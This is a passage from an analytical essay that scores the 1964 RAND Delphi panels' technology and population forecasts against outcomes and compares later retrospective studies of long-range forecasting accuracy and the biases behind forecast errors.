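| Translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | About 2016 | After 2016 |
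| Displacement of 25% of the work force | Between 1974 and 1979 | No clear date | Not yet |
| Widespread automatic management decisions | 1979 | 1970s | Not yet |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 | 1970s | 2020s |
| IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 2023 | After 2023 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | Between 1990 and 2010 | 1990s | Not yet |
| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 and 2020 | 2004 | Not yet |

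The results for translation depend on how each forecast was worded. The science panel predicted when "automated language translators" would arrive. By about 1970 the US Air Force was using a program called SYSTRAN to produce rough but useful translations of Russian technical texts, so that forecast can count as correct. The automation panel predicted when a translator would have "correct grammar", which is a much harder task. Programs often failed at it until Google and others switched to neural networks around 2016, so the panel's date was nearly forty years too early.

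Computer diagnosis also began as a demonstration. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program of several hundred rules that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 trial, outside specialists rated its recommendations for meningitis patients at least as highly as those of Stanford's doctors. But hospitals never used it routinely, and millions of people began getting useful interpretations of their symptoms from computers only in the 2020s. The later date fits the panel's "no longer negligible" rule better. A minority of the panel expected to wait more than 25 years, partly because some symptoms are hard to quantify, and they were right if we use the later date.

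The IQ item is the clearest test. The panel originally considered a question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, but the organisers replaced it with one about test scores. In the last round, the panel saw an argument for a date within twenty years, on the grounds that researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. Programs couldn't rival people at recognising the contents of ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

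In 2012, researchers at the University of Gothenburg reported that a program had scored 150 on number series and visual patterns. But they had built it for those kinds of puzzles, and the 1964 item required a machine that could answer questions printed in English. In early 2023, the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. That satisfies the item's wording, which says the questions are "possibly" accompanied by diagrams. Requiring a full test with pictures would give a later date but barely change the score. The machine arrived at least 33 years after the median and 12 years after the panel's likely 90% year.

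Roivainen also found that ChatGPT could fail simple riddles despite its high score. The panel's definition doesn't require any ability beyond the test. This makes the forecast easy to score, but a forecaster who got the date right could still have been wrong about what such a machine could do.

The employment forecast is much harder to score. The chart refers to automation of office work and services "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force". It doesn't specify whether this means a quarter of all workers or only of those in offices and services, or whether someone who quickly finds another job counts as displaced. Clerical work's share of American employment was still rising in the 1970s, so a net loss on that scale didn't happen on time. Over the following decades, computers took over much of the work of typists, filing clerks and telephone operators, but there is no obvious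 year when displacement reached 25%. A third of the panel expected automation to bring social upheavals, while most thought countermeasures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption.

The forecast of automatic management decisions in "industrial and national planning" came true in some industries but not in national planning. Oil companies were using mathematical programs to plan refinery output by the 1960s, and airlines later let software adjust the number of seats sold at each fare. In both cases, software took over decisions that managers used to make. Governments use computer models too, but people still decide national plans.

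The car forecast combined two technologies. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, went on sale in the 1990s, and in 1997 engineers demonstrated automated cars on a special stretch of motorway in San Diego. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, ten years after the latest possible median. Its cars navigate ordinary roads on their own, and nobody has built the network of automated highways that the panel had in mind.

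The panellists disagreed widely about when brain–computer links would arrive. The automation panel's quartiles were 1985 and 2600, so its median of 2010 is not very informative. In 2004 a paralysed man moved a cursor using an implant, but he was regaining a lost ability, as later patients have. The item described an extension of human intelligence, and by that standard both panels' forecasts were too early.

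The automation panel did better with information retrieval. It forecast automated searching of legal information between 1974 and 1979, and the Lexis service opened to lawyers in 1973. Electronic links between shops and banks also developed at roughly the expected time. The median forecast for sophisticated teaching machines, which the questionnaire described as choosing the next question according to the last answer, fell in the same period. Such programs existed in the 1960s but only became widespread decades later.

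### World population

The population panel's numbers are the easiest to check, and it underestimated growth at every date.

| Year | Panel's median | Actual population | When the world reached the panel's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion | 4.8 billion | About 1978 |
| 2000 | 5.1 billion | 6.2 billion | About 1988 |
| 2100 | About 8 billion | The UN projects about 10 billion | 2022 |

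The forecast for 2000 was 17% too low. A simple baseline would have done better. The panel started from about 3.1 billion people in 1963, when the population was growing by roughly 2% a year. Continuing at that rate for 37 years gives

$$3.1 \times 1.02^{37} \approx 6.4 \text{ billion}$$

which is only about 0.3 billion too high, while the panel was about 1.1 billion too low. Demographic expertise made the forecast worse over this period.

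The baseline's advantage doesn't last. The same calculation gives 10.8 billion people for 2026, compared with an actual population of about 8.3 billion, and more than 46 billion for 2100. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected it too soon. After the second round, the organisers reported that members expected the annual birth rate to fall to about 20 per thousand by 2050 and the death rate to stay at 10 or above. The death rate was below 10 by 1990, and the birth rate reached 20 around 2010. Both fell faster than the panel expected, but the earlier fall in deaths left many more people alive. Gordon and Helmer wondered at the time whether the forecasts would have remained so "optimistic" if the panel had spent another round or two examining its reasons.

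### Earlier reviews of the study

The first review came too soon to judge most of the forecasts. The Institute for the Future (IFTF) lists it as R. Ament's *Comparison of Delphi Forecasting Studies in 1964 and 1969*. Gordon dates the paper to 1970 and cites it as a review made with hindsight, but by the end of that year only four of the 19 median dates in the table had passed. A comparison with the 1969 panel could show whether expert opinion had changed, but for most items it couldn't show which panel was right. Two panels can agree and both be wrong, especially if they share assumptions about space budgets or computers.

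Gordon's own later review is much more favourable than the strict count. He lists 13 forecasts as on target and five as big misses: fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, a population below 6 billion in 2000, and a crewed landing on Mars. All 13 hits come from the first 19 items on the science panel's chart. He lists three others from that group as misses and leaves out three more, on physical theory, seabed mining and the treatment of psychosis. He lists no hits from the automation or space panels, and he leaves out both the Moon landing and the Moon base, which was never built.

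He calls it a "cursory review", and he mostly checks whether something exists, not whether it arrived on time, so language translation counts as a hit. His summary also makes some forecasts easier to meet. "Reliable" weather forecasts become "more reliable" ones, X-ray and gamma-ray lasers become X-ray lasers, and widely accepted personality-changing drugs become psychotropic drugs. On general immunisation, though, he is stricter than a generous scorer would be.

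Bauman likewise concludes that many of the predictions came true, citing artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation. She also notes that robotics has eliminated some jobs, which is true, but they amount to far less than 25% of the work force. She finds the panel off by about 80 years on world population, because it expected 8 billion people by 2100 and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. Her arithmetic is right, but Gordon and Helmer said that their picture of 2100 was "not a prediction", only what thoughtful people considered conceivable. Their forecast for 2000 is fairer to score, and the world reached that population about twelve years early.

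In two cases the RAND article attributes a panel's answer to one person. It describes the breeding of intelligent apes and whales for labour as one expert's idea, and says that one panellist predicted control of gravity and its use to lift enemy troops off the ground. One member may well have suggested each idea in the first round, but the science panel gave median dates for both, 2020 and the 2060s, with at least a quarter of respondents answering "never". Gordon and Helmer, not the panel, added the use against enemy troops, in a column of possible military uses that they labelled as their own extrapolation.

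## Do other long-range forecasts show the same record?

Researchers have scored several collections of long-range forecasts besides the 1964 study, with success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of this spread comes from the choice of forecasts and the scoring rules, so ranking the raw rates would be a mistake. A few patterns still recur across the collections.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

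The closest comparison is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, whose work supplied most of the book. Kahn and Wiener wrote three years after Gordon and Helmer and looked about as far ahead, but they didn't use a Delphi panel and gave all 100 innovations the same deadline.

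For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate the forecasts independently. As Muehlhauser describes the scale, 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

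This rule is stricter than it looks. If six of eight judges give an innovation a 2 and the other two give it a 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails, even though three quarters of the judges thought the innovation had arrived. The scale also mixes whether an innovation arrived with how impressive the forecast was. But the result doesn't seem to depend much on these quirks. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston and a former colleague of Albright's, judged the same list independently and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% came close.

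Albright's judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The judges also gave low ratings to the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

How bad 45% is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were, and they were vague about it. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or that they gave each of 90 to 95 innovations a "great likelihood", which might be as low as 65%.

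Muehlhauser favours the first reading because Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, so each of the 100 likelier innovations should have had a probability above that, and at least 83 should have arrived. A total of 45 is about ten standard deviations too low if the innovations are independent, and still about three if they have the weak correlation of 0.1 used earlier for the 1964 items.

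Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions are typically right 70 to 80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse than that on Muehlhauser's reading, and were still overconfident on the milder reading. The 1964 panels did better, because the years by which they were 90% sure an event would happen left room for long delays.

### Forecasts with a date

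A list with a single deadline can't show whether forecasters were a few years early or late. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that each gave a date. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that study's success rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

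Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then extended this work, which was for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first project checked 310 forecasts, and by 2012 the larger one had extracted 2,279 from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. The 2018 study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, was a follow-up restricted to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment, and about 35% succeeded.

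The 16 documents included Gordon and Helmer's report and Kahn and Wiener's book. Kahn and Wiener had 12 successes in 32 forecasts, or 37.5%. Gordon and Helmer had a success rate of only 16% on 61 forecasts, the lowest of any document with more than 15 forecasts.

That figure makes the 1964 study look much worse than it was. A median date is only an even-odds date, so even a perfectly calibrated panel would often miss the window. Suppose a panel expects an event in $x$ years. It puts 50% of the probability in the $x$ years before the median and, using the panels' typical ratio of 1.8, another 40% in the $0.8x$ years after it. Both work out at an average of $50\%/x$ per year. If the probability is spread evenly, a window reaching 30% of $x$ to either side of the median contains

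$$0.6x \times \frac{50\%}{x} = 30\%$$

of it. Mullins used a different window for forecasts that came with a range. The study's spreadsheet lists some of the 1964 items with the panel's quartiles as their range, and since a typical quartile range was about $x$ years wide, it would contain about half of the probability. So 16% should be compared with something between 30% and 50%. It is still a poor result, but much less poor than it sounds.

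Events that came too early also counted as failures. Mullins classed 61 forecasts as expert judgment, all but one of them from Gordon and Helmer. Twenty-two of these events had happened, but only ten inside the window. Excluding three extreme cases, the events that happened came on average about six years earlier than forecast. Some of these early arrivals are doubtful. In 1964, soldiers were forecast to be using a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, but Mullins points out that the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers took cases like this as a sign that they were probably misreading the forecast.

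Mullins concludes that all seven forecasting methods in the study did better than a random guess, but the test can't show this for the experts. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, while the experts succeeded 17% of the time once the extreme cases were removed. The test found only that this shortfall could be due to chance. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the studies for Open Philanthropy, also wasn't convinced by their models of a random guess.

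Mullins also found that forecasts based on numerical trends beat expert judgment, and that 49% of the trend forecasts succeeded. Fye and colleagues had found the same advantage in their technology forecasts. But the experts in the 2018 comparison are almost entirely the 1964 panels, and half of the trend forecasts come from a single United Nations study of urban and rural population. Population changes slowly and people have long counted it, so extending its curve is easier than predicting when fusion power will arrive. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether experts would do better by using trends on the same questions.

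Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at dates. They concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen, and trends for predicting when. The later study doesn't support this view of experts. In the 2018 data, only 33% of the events experts forecast had happened, compared with 67% of those forecast from trends.

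The effect of forecast length also disappeared. Fye and colleagues found much lower accuracy beyond ten years, whereas Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. These rates are hard to interpret because the scoring window grows with the length of the forecast, from three years wide for a five-year forecast to 18 years wide for a 30-year forecast. Long forecasts could be off by many more years and still succeed just as often.

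Both studies did agree that forecasters' dates were too late about as often as they were too early. But in Mullins's analysis this result covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened, so the forecasters could still have been far too optimistic about how many of the predicted events would happen.

### Collections that scored above 70%

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable conclusion about forecasts of military technology. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, with four to ten judges for each. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

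The judges could give partial credit. For example, six of the seven who rated a forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it half a point. A forecast earned full credit if, anywhere in the developed world, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. Kott and Perconti didn't require armies to adopt the system, because the spread of a weapon depends on wars and budgets as well as on technology. But this standard is far easier to meet than "widespread use", which several of the 1964 items required.

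The scorers also rewrote hedged statements as plain ones. If a source had written that something was possible by 2020 given enough progress, they scored it as a claim that the thing would exist. This could have lowered the score, because it turned possibilities into predictions. They left out statements that were too vague to judge, which other scorers would have had to argue about. They finished scoring in 2018, so some technologies still had two years to arrive.

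The result depends on how one counts. Only 73% of the forecasts scored above half a point, while 81% scored half a point or more. Kott and Perconti also counted forecasts that pointed to a promising direction of research, whether or not the technology existed, and got 89%. That last figure doesn't measure whether the technology arrived, and almost any sensible research agenda would score well on it. Both men were leaders of the Army's research laboratory, which had an interest in long-range forecasts being useful. The biggest gap in their study, which they acknowledged, is that they didn't count important technologies that nobody had forecast.

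Smaller Delphi studies in health care have similar scores. Kott and Perconti describe a 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente that revisited 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. The original forecasters had predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't, and 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right after 30 years. Tossing a coin for each scenario would give nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. So the panel probably did better than chance, but the evidence is weak.

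Finley and Parente checked another of these panels in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (2019). In 1987, Parente had asked 50 licensed professionals about 31 possible developments in the treatment of people with impaired thinking or memory. Thirty years later, the two researchers used national health statistics and a poll of 12 practitioners to check the outcomes. The panel was right about whether a development would occur roughly 80% of the time, and its dates were accurate to within one to five years. When it was wrong, it had more often predicted something that didn't happen than missed something that did. The panellists were forecasting changes in their own profession, which they could partly bring about themselves.

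An earlier follow-up with a Delphi panel was much less encouraging. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 study to review their forecasts. They had been too optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Eight years is early to judge a long-range forecast, but long enough to see that the near-term dates have slipped.

Governments have since made Delphi surveys a regular part of planning. Doos and colleagues (2016) credit Japan with leading the way, with Delphi-style surveys every five years from 1971 that look up to 30 years ahead. The periods covered by the surveys of the 1970s and 1980s have therefore ended. Britain followed with its own foresight programme, and Brandes (2009) assessed its expert estimates in *The UK technology foresight programme*. National surveys resemble the 1964 study more closely than Kahn and Wiener's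 book does, because they also collect dates from panels of specialists.

### Why the success rates differ so much

| Evaluation | Forecasts | Years ahead | Judges | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from 1967 | 33 | 8 experts | Average rating of "good prediction" or better | About 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | 33 | 1 futurist | Clearly arrived by 2000 | 49% |
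| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Mostly under 20 | Research team | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | 10 or more | Research team | Within 30%, or within a stated range | 35% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 mental health scenarios from 1981 | 30 | – | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
| Finley and Parente | 31 rehabilitation scenarios from 1987 | Up to 30 | 12 practitioners, plus statistics | Happened or not, as predicted | About 80% |
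| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies from the 1990s | 20–29 | 10 Army scientists | Working system exists, with partial credit | 76% |

The best evidence that scoring rules matter comes from different scores for the same forecasts. Hines scored Kahn and Wiener at 49%, and would have scored them at 74% if he had accepted near misses. Mullins scored the 1964 forecasts at 16%, but 48% or 84% of the 62 items due by 2026 have happened, depending on how one reads the items. The last two figures come from the same panels, though they use a somewhat different selection of items and count those that happened late. If two unrelated studies reported scores of 40% and 80%, the scoring rules alone could easily explain the gap.

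The difference in difficulty is just as important. Half of the predictions in the 1981 mental health study were that something would not happen, and such predictions are often safe because most imagined changes don't occur. Mullins's collection contains no forecasts of this kind. Guessing would therefore succeed 50% of the time in the first study and, by Mullins's estimate, 21% of the time in the second. The trend forecasts did better relative to guessing despite their lower score, since their 49% beat it by 28 percentage points and the mental health panel's 72% beat it by 22.

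Nobody can do the same calculation for Kahn and Wiener or for the military forecasts because, as with the 1964 study, no one asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) came closer to this comparison in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, which scored probabilities that specialists and generalists had given in 1988 and 1997 for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. Having two groups let the researchers see this advantage, which a single success rate would not have shown.

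The overall rate also depends on which forecasts could be checked. Mullins judged 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but checked only 57% of them, for lack of time and reliable information. Population forecasts are easy to check, and they made up almost a third of the final sample. If they are also easier to get right, the overall rate overstates how accurate long-range forecasts are in general.

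Judges differ most over individual futurists, whose predictions are often loose. Karnofsky considered the record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein fine overall. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions for 30 or more years ahead were right, and about 35% of Heinlein's, and Karnofsky thought Asimov's hits were the most impressive. Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their record terrible, giving Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. An admirer of Kurzweil had scored the same list of Kurzweil's predictions at 86%. Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of their subject, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, but he had picked these people from memory because he already thought they had done well. He also gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions made in bets against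 other people's bad ones, so a perfect score needn't show much foresight. Karnofsky and Luu chose different people and applied different standards, and I wouldn't treat either result as typical.

### What recurs

Forecasters in several unrelated collections expected more to happen than did. Kahn and Wiener's list shows this most clearly because they were so confident in it. The rehabilitation panel made the same kind of mistake despite its good score, and Kreling's panellists found it in their own forecasts. The 1964 space panel made it too, forecasting a Moon base and a landing on Mars. The military forecasts aren't evidence either way, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges, leaving no stated confidence to compare with the outcomes.

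The other recurring result is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. He attributed this to steady trends in cost and capability that people could already see in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous machines were more accurate, though nothing in their data explained why. According to New Space Economy, the larger 2012 collection showed the same pattern, but the same team built it by extending the earlier one, so it shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.

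Kott and Perconti also found this advantage in their military forecasts. Forecasts about technologies for gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about technologies with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance. They chose the two groups after seeing which categories had scored well, so the statistical test is somewhat too favourable, but Albright's result had given them a reason to make this comparison.

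Some of the gap also comes from how they built the list. The lowest-scoring category, weapons fired at visible targets, averaged 0.50. It includes one forecast that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons, as well as a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong, and the category has only nine forecasts.

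In the 1964 study, the automation panel's advantage depends on how strictly the forecasts are scored. The panel did best on the generous count, but on the strict one its 56% isn't far above the science panel's 50% or the space panel's 42%. Kurzweil's record is a warning against expecting such an advantage. He wrote largely about computers and relied on their exponential progress, and Luu thinks this is where he went wrong, because he assumed that the growth would keep accelerating and would spread to everything else.

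"Computing" also covers different things in these studies. Albright's field includes communications, and Kott and Perconti's group includes sensors and electronic warfare. Fye's category of robots and autonomous machines comes closest to artificial intelligence. None of the scores is specifically for forecasts of when machines would match human thinking, and the automation panel's dates for that were decades too early.

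## Why were the panels too optimistic about some things and too pessimistic about others?

It is easy to explain a failed forecast once the outcome is known, so an explanation is more credible if it also fits the forecasts that came true. For instance, if the space panel's main mistake was to assume that governments would keep paying for space projects, we would expect the cheaper projects to have happened and the most expensive ones to have failed.

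### Assuming that the money would continue

NASA's share of US federal spending was rising quickly when the panel answered. It peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and fell to about 1% by the mid-1970s. Communications satellites and uncrewed probes survived the cuts, but the Moon base and the Mars landing didn't. The nuclear rocket shows the effect of the cuts especially clearly, because the technology worked. American engineers ran reactor engines on test stands in Nevada in the 1960s, but the government cancelled the programme in 1973, when it no longer planned any mission that needed them.

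Funding explains only some of the panel's errors. Laser communication never needed an Apollo-sized budget, but operators had little reason to switch to it because radio links kept improving. Even a richer NASA might not have landed people on Mars by 1990.

Gordon and Helmer noticed a related assumption in the weapons panel's answers. For a few weapons, the panel's final date was later than the date it had given earlier for development without a crash programme. They thought the panellists had most likely tacitly assumed at first that there would be a decision to go ahead with the weapon, and so had estimated how long the work would take rather than when the weapon would be ready. The difference matters a great deal, because the panel thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half for more than half of the weapons.

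### Underrating the difficulty

Fusion researchers often blame a lack of money too. A 1976 US government plan estimated that fusion would never become practical at the lowest level of spending it considered, and actual budgets later fell below that level. But the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, had the money and still missed its target. Its staff finished the machine in 2009 and planned to reach ignition, where the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by 2012. They succeeded in December 2022, about ten years late. Underfunding may well have delayed fusion power, but researchers also underestimated how hard the physics was.

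The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) includes it among the biases that affect technology forecasts. It can arise because people add up only the steps they foresee, and unforeseen steps nearly always make the work longer. The error should be largest where nobody has built anything similar. The 1964 results fit that reasonably well, since the space panel was accurate about the next few rockets and satellites, while the science panel was far too early on fusion. The automation panel's forecast for the IQ-test machine also fits, because one argument for an early date rested on the assumption that researchers would soon solve pattern recognition.

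### Confusing a working device with one in wide use

A technology can work for decades without spreading. In the late 1930s, several American radio stations broadcast facsimile newspapers to printers in people's homes, but few people wanted them. Automated diagnosis also spread slowly.

If panellists were thinking of a demonstration when the question was about common use, items that required "widespread use" should have arrived later than forecast more often than other items. The automation panel's forecasts for sophisticated teaching machines and robot household servants fit this pattern. But the idea is hard to test properly on the 1964 lists, because most items don't make clear how widely the technology had to be used. It also can't explain the forecasts for fusion power or regional weather control, because there has been no working demonstration of what the panel described in either case.

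### Hope and self-interest

The best-known evidence that specialists are too hopeful about their own subjects is Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002). Tichy analysed two national Delphi surveys, from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, in which respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic. Respondents who claimed more knowledge were more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributed the experts' optimism to their involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get it adopted.

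The earlier article *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft* (Tichy, 2000) describes how the Austrian survey worked. Expert groups in seven fields, including materials, medical technology and transport, picked about 270 innovations in which Austria might lead within fifteen years. The organisers sent the list to 3,750 other experts, who rated each innovation and then reconsidered their ratings after seeing the overall results. Scientists were more hopeful than average about Austria's chances of leading in research, and business people were more hopeful about its chances of leading commercially, so each group was more optimistic about the part it would carry out itself.

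The fifteen years weren't over when Tichy wrote, so the analysis shows that specialists were more optimistic than other respondents, but not that they were wrong. Specialists might be more hopeful because they know about promising work that others haven't heard of. The 1964 study provides only a weak test of whether being close to a subject leads people to predict earlier dates. Its automation and science panels both predicted when a brain–computer link would arrive. The link was in the automation panel's subject area, and that panel's median date was ten years earlier than the science panel's. But both panels' ranges were so wide that the gap could easily be due to chance.

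Forecasts of passenger numbers show the effect of interests more clearly, because the outcomes are known. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that, in a set of large transport projects, rail traffic fell short of the forecast by 51.4% on average, while road traffic exceeded it by 9.5%. The forecasts missed by more than 20% in 84% of rail projects and 50% of road projects. If demand were simply hard to predict, we would expect errors in both directions. An average shortfall of about half suggests that hope or self-interest raised the rail forecasts, though we can't tell which from these figures.

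Panellists' hopes can bias their forecasts even when they have nothing to sell. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies. Participants rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The bias shrank over successive rounds but didn't always disappear. It distorts the median most when the whole panel wants the same outcome, because the members' biases then don't cancel out.

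Ecken and colleagues also proposed a way of adjusting the panel's probabilities afterwards, using each person's desirability ratings. Beiderbeck and colleagues (2021) applied it in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, but found it laborious and recommended simpler checks, such as calculating the correlation between desirability and probability. Some of that correlation may be justified, because people put money and effort into what they want, which may make a desirable technology more likely to arrive. Removing the whole correlation could therefore make the forecast worse.

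The 1964 study tilted strongly towards desirable developments from the start, because the science panel's opening question asked for breakthroughs that were "urgently needed". The automation panel also rated ten measures against unemployment, and its ratings of their desirability and probability were highly correlated. Creating new kinds of jobs ranked highest, and a law to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked lowest. The correlation may reflect wishful thinking, or the panel may have expected governments to choose good policies.

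Centralised wiretapping gives a better test because it was an unwelcome development. The automation panel placed it last of 25 items, after one with a median of 2024. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American and British intelligence agencies were already collecting communications in bulk. The panel's date was therefore at least eleven years too late for something few of its members can have wanted. But one case is weak evidence, and the panel also gave a distant date to the world agreements on a guaranteed economic minimum, which many members presumably did want.

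One panellist suggested that some forecasts might help bring about or prevent what they described. Gordon and Helmer granted that this could tempt a respondent to play politics, choosing between "what he thinks is right and what he thinks is true". A 2025 review of Delphi research, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, likewise lists personal and institutional interests among the influences on panellists' answers.

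*Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (Winkler and Moser, 2016) separates the biases by when they act. Wishful thinking, the wording of the question and anchoring (the pull of any number the panellist has already seen) affect the first estimate. TRW's organisers risked anchoring when they sent out their draft list with the dates filled in. In later rounds, panellists feel pressure to join the majority, but they also tend to keep their first opinion despite good arguments against it. So agreement at the end of a Delphi doesn't show that the panel has corrected its first estimates.

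### Expecting steady growth

A common explanation for forecasts that are too cautious is that people imagine steady growth when the real growth is exponential. Suppose a quantity doubles every $d$ years. Over the last $d$ years it has grown by half of its present level, and someone who expects the same increase in every future period will think it needs $2d(K-1)$ years to reach $K$ times that level. It will actually take

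$$d \log_2 K$$

years. If computers double in power every two years, they will be four times as powerful in four years, but the forecaster expects this to take twelve. For a thousandfold increase, the true wait is about 20 years and the forecast is about 4,000. The error is small at first and then becomes enormous.

Few of the RAND panels' forecasts about computing were too late. More of them should have been if steady extrapolation had misled the panels, because Gordon Moore didn't publish his observation about the exponential growth of computer chips until 1965, a year too late for them to use. Legal search arrived slightly earlier than forecast, but grammatical translation and the IQ-test machine arrived decades late. Exponential growth in a resource doesn't guarantee that everything that uses it will arrive early. Computers became vastly faster and cheaper, but for most of that time nobody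 knew how to program them to do either.

Most of the 1964 forecasts that came true early did so because the technology already existed or was nearly ready, like the contraceptive pill and American anti-satellite missiles. The panellists may have been expecting a better version, or may not have known about the existing work, particularly where it was secret.

Steady extrapolation seems to better explain underestimates of how many people would use something. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but notes that mobile phones, computers, cars and railways all spread more widely than people expected. He adds that the spread of a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs so slowly at first that it looks almost flat, then rises steeply and levels off.

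Exponential trends don't last forever, though. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change. World population has fallen well below its old trend since 2000. Aircraft speeds rose for half a century before 1964, and extrapolating that trend would have made commercial ballistic transport by 2000 seem quite plausible. Today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s.

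### Are near dates too early and distant dates too late?

Across the 19 items with printed medians, the panels expected near developments too late and distant ones too soon. Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future in the 1970s and 1980s, is credited with the rule that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Applied to dates, that rule implies that panels would err in the opposite direction in both cases.

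| Median date | Items | Early on at least one reading | Late or not yet on every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1971 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1974–1986 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990–2024 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

The sample is small, and little time has passed since the median dates for the animal workers and economic agreements in the bottom row. Still, events with distant medians had decades to come early, and none of these nine did. Wiretapping is one of the few distant items that fit the rule, but it isn't in the table because its median wasn't printed. Mullins's larger collection doesn't support the rule either, since its forecast dates were too early about as often as too late.

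Amara's rule is about a technology's effects, so it could be true even if the dates don't follow it. The internet had less effect on shops in 2000 than investors had hoped and far more by 2020. But I wouldn't use the rule to correct a forecast, because it doesn't define how long the short run lasts and almost any history can be made to fit it afterwards.

### Questions that didn't fit what came

Some forecasts were category errors, which can't be called early or late because they described something different from what happened. The science panel predicted a date for a central data store with wide access, but people got millions of connected computers with no centre. The automation panel expected homes to print facsimile newspapers, with a median date between 1990 and 2010. Newspapers began publishing on the web in the mid-1990s, so the panel was right about when people would receive the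 news electronically at home but wrong about the machine they would use.

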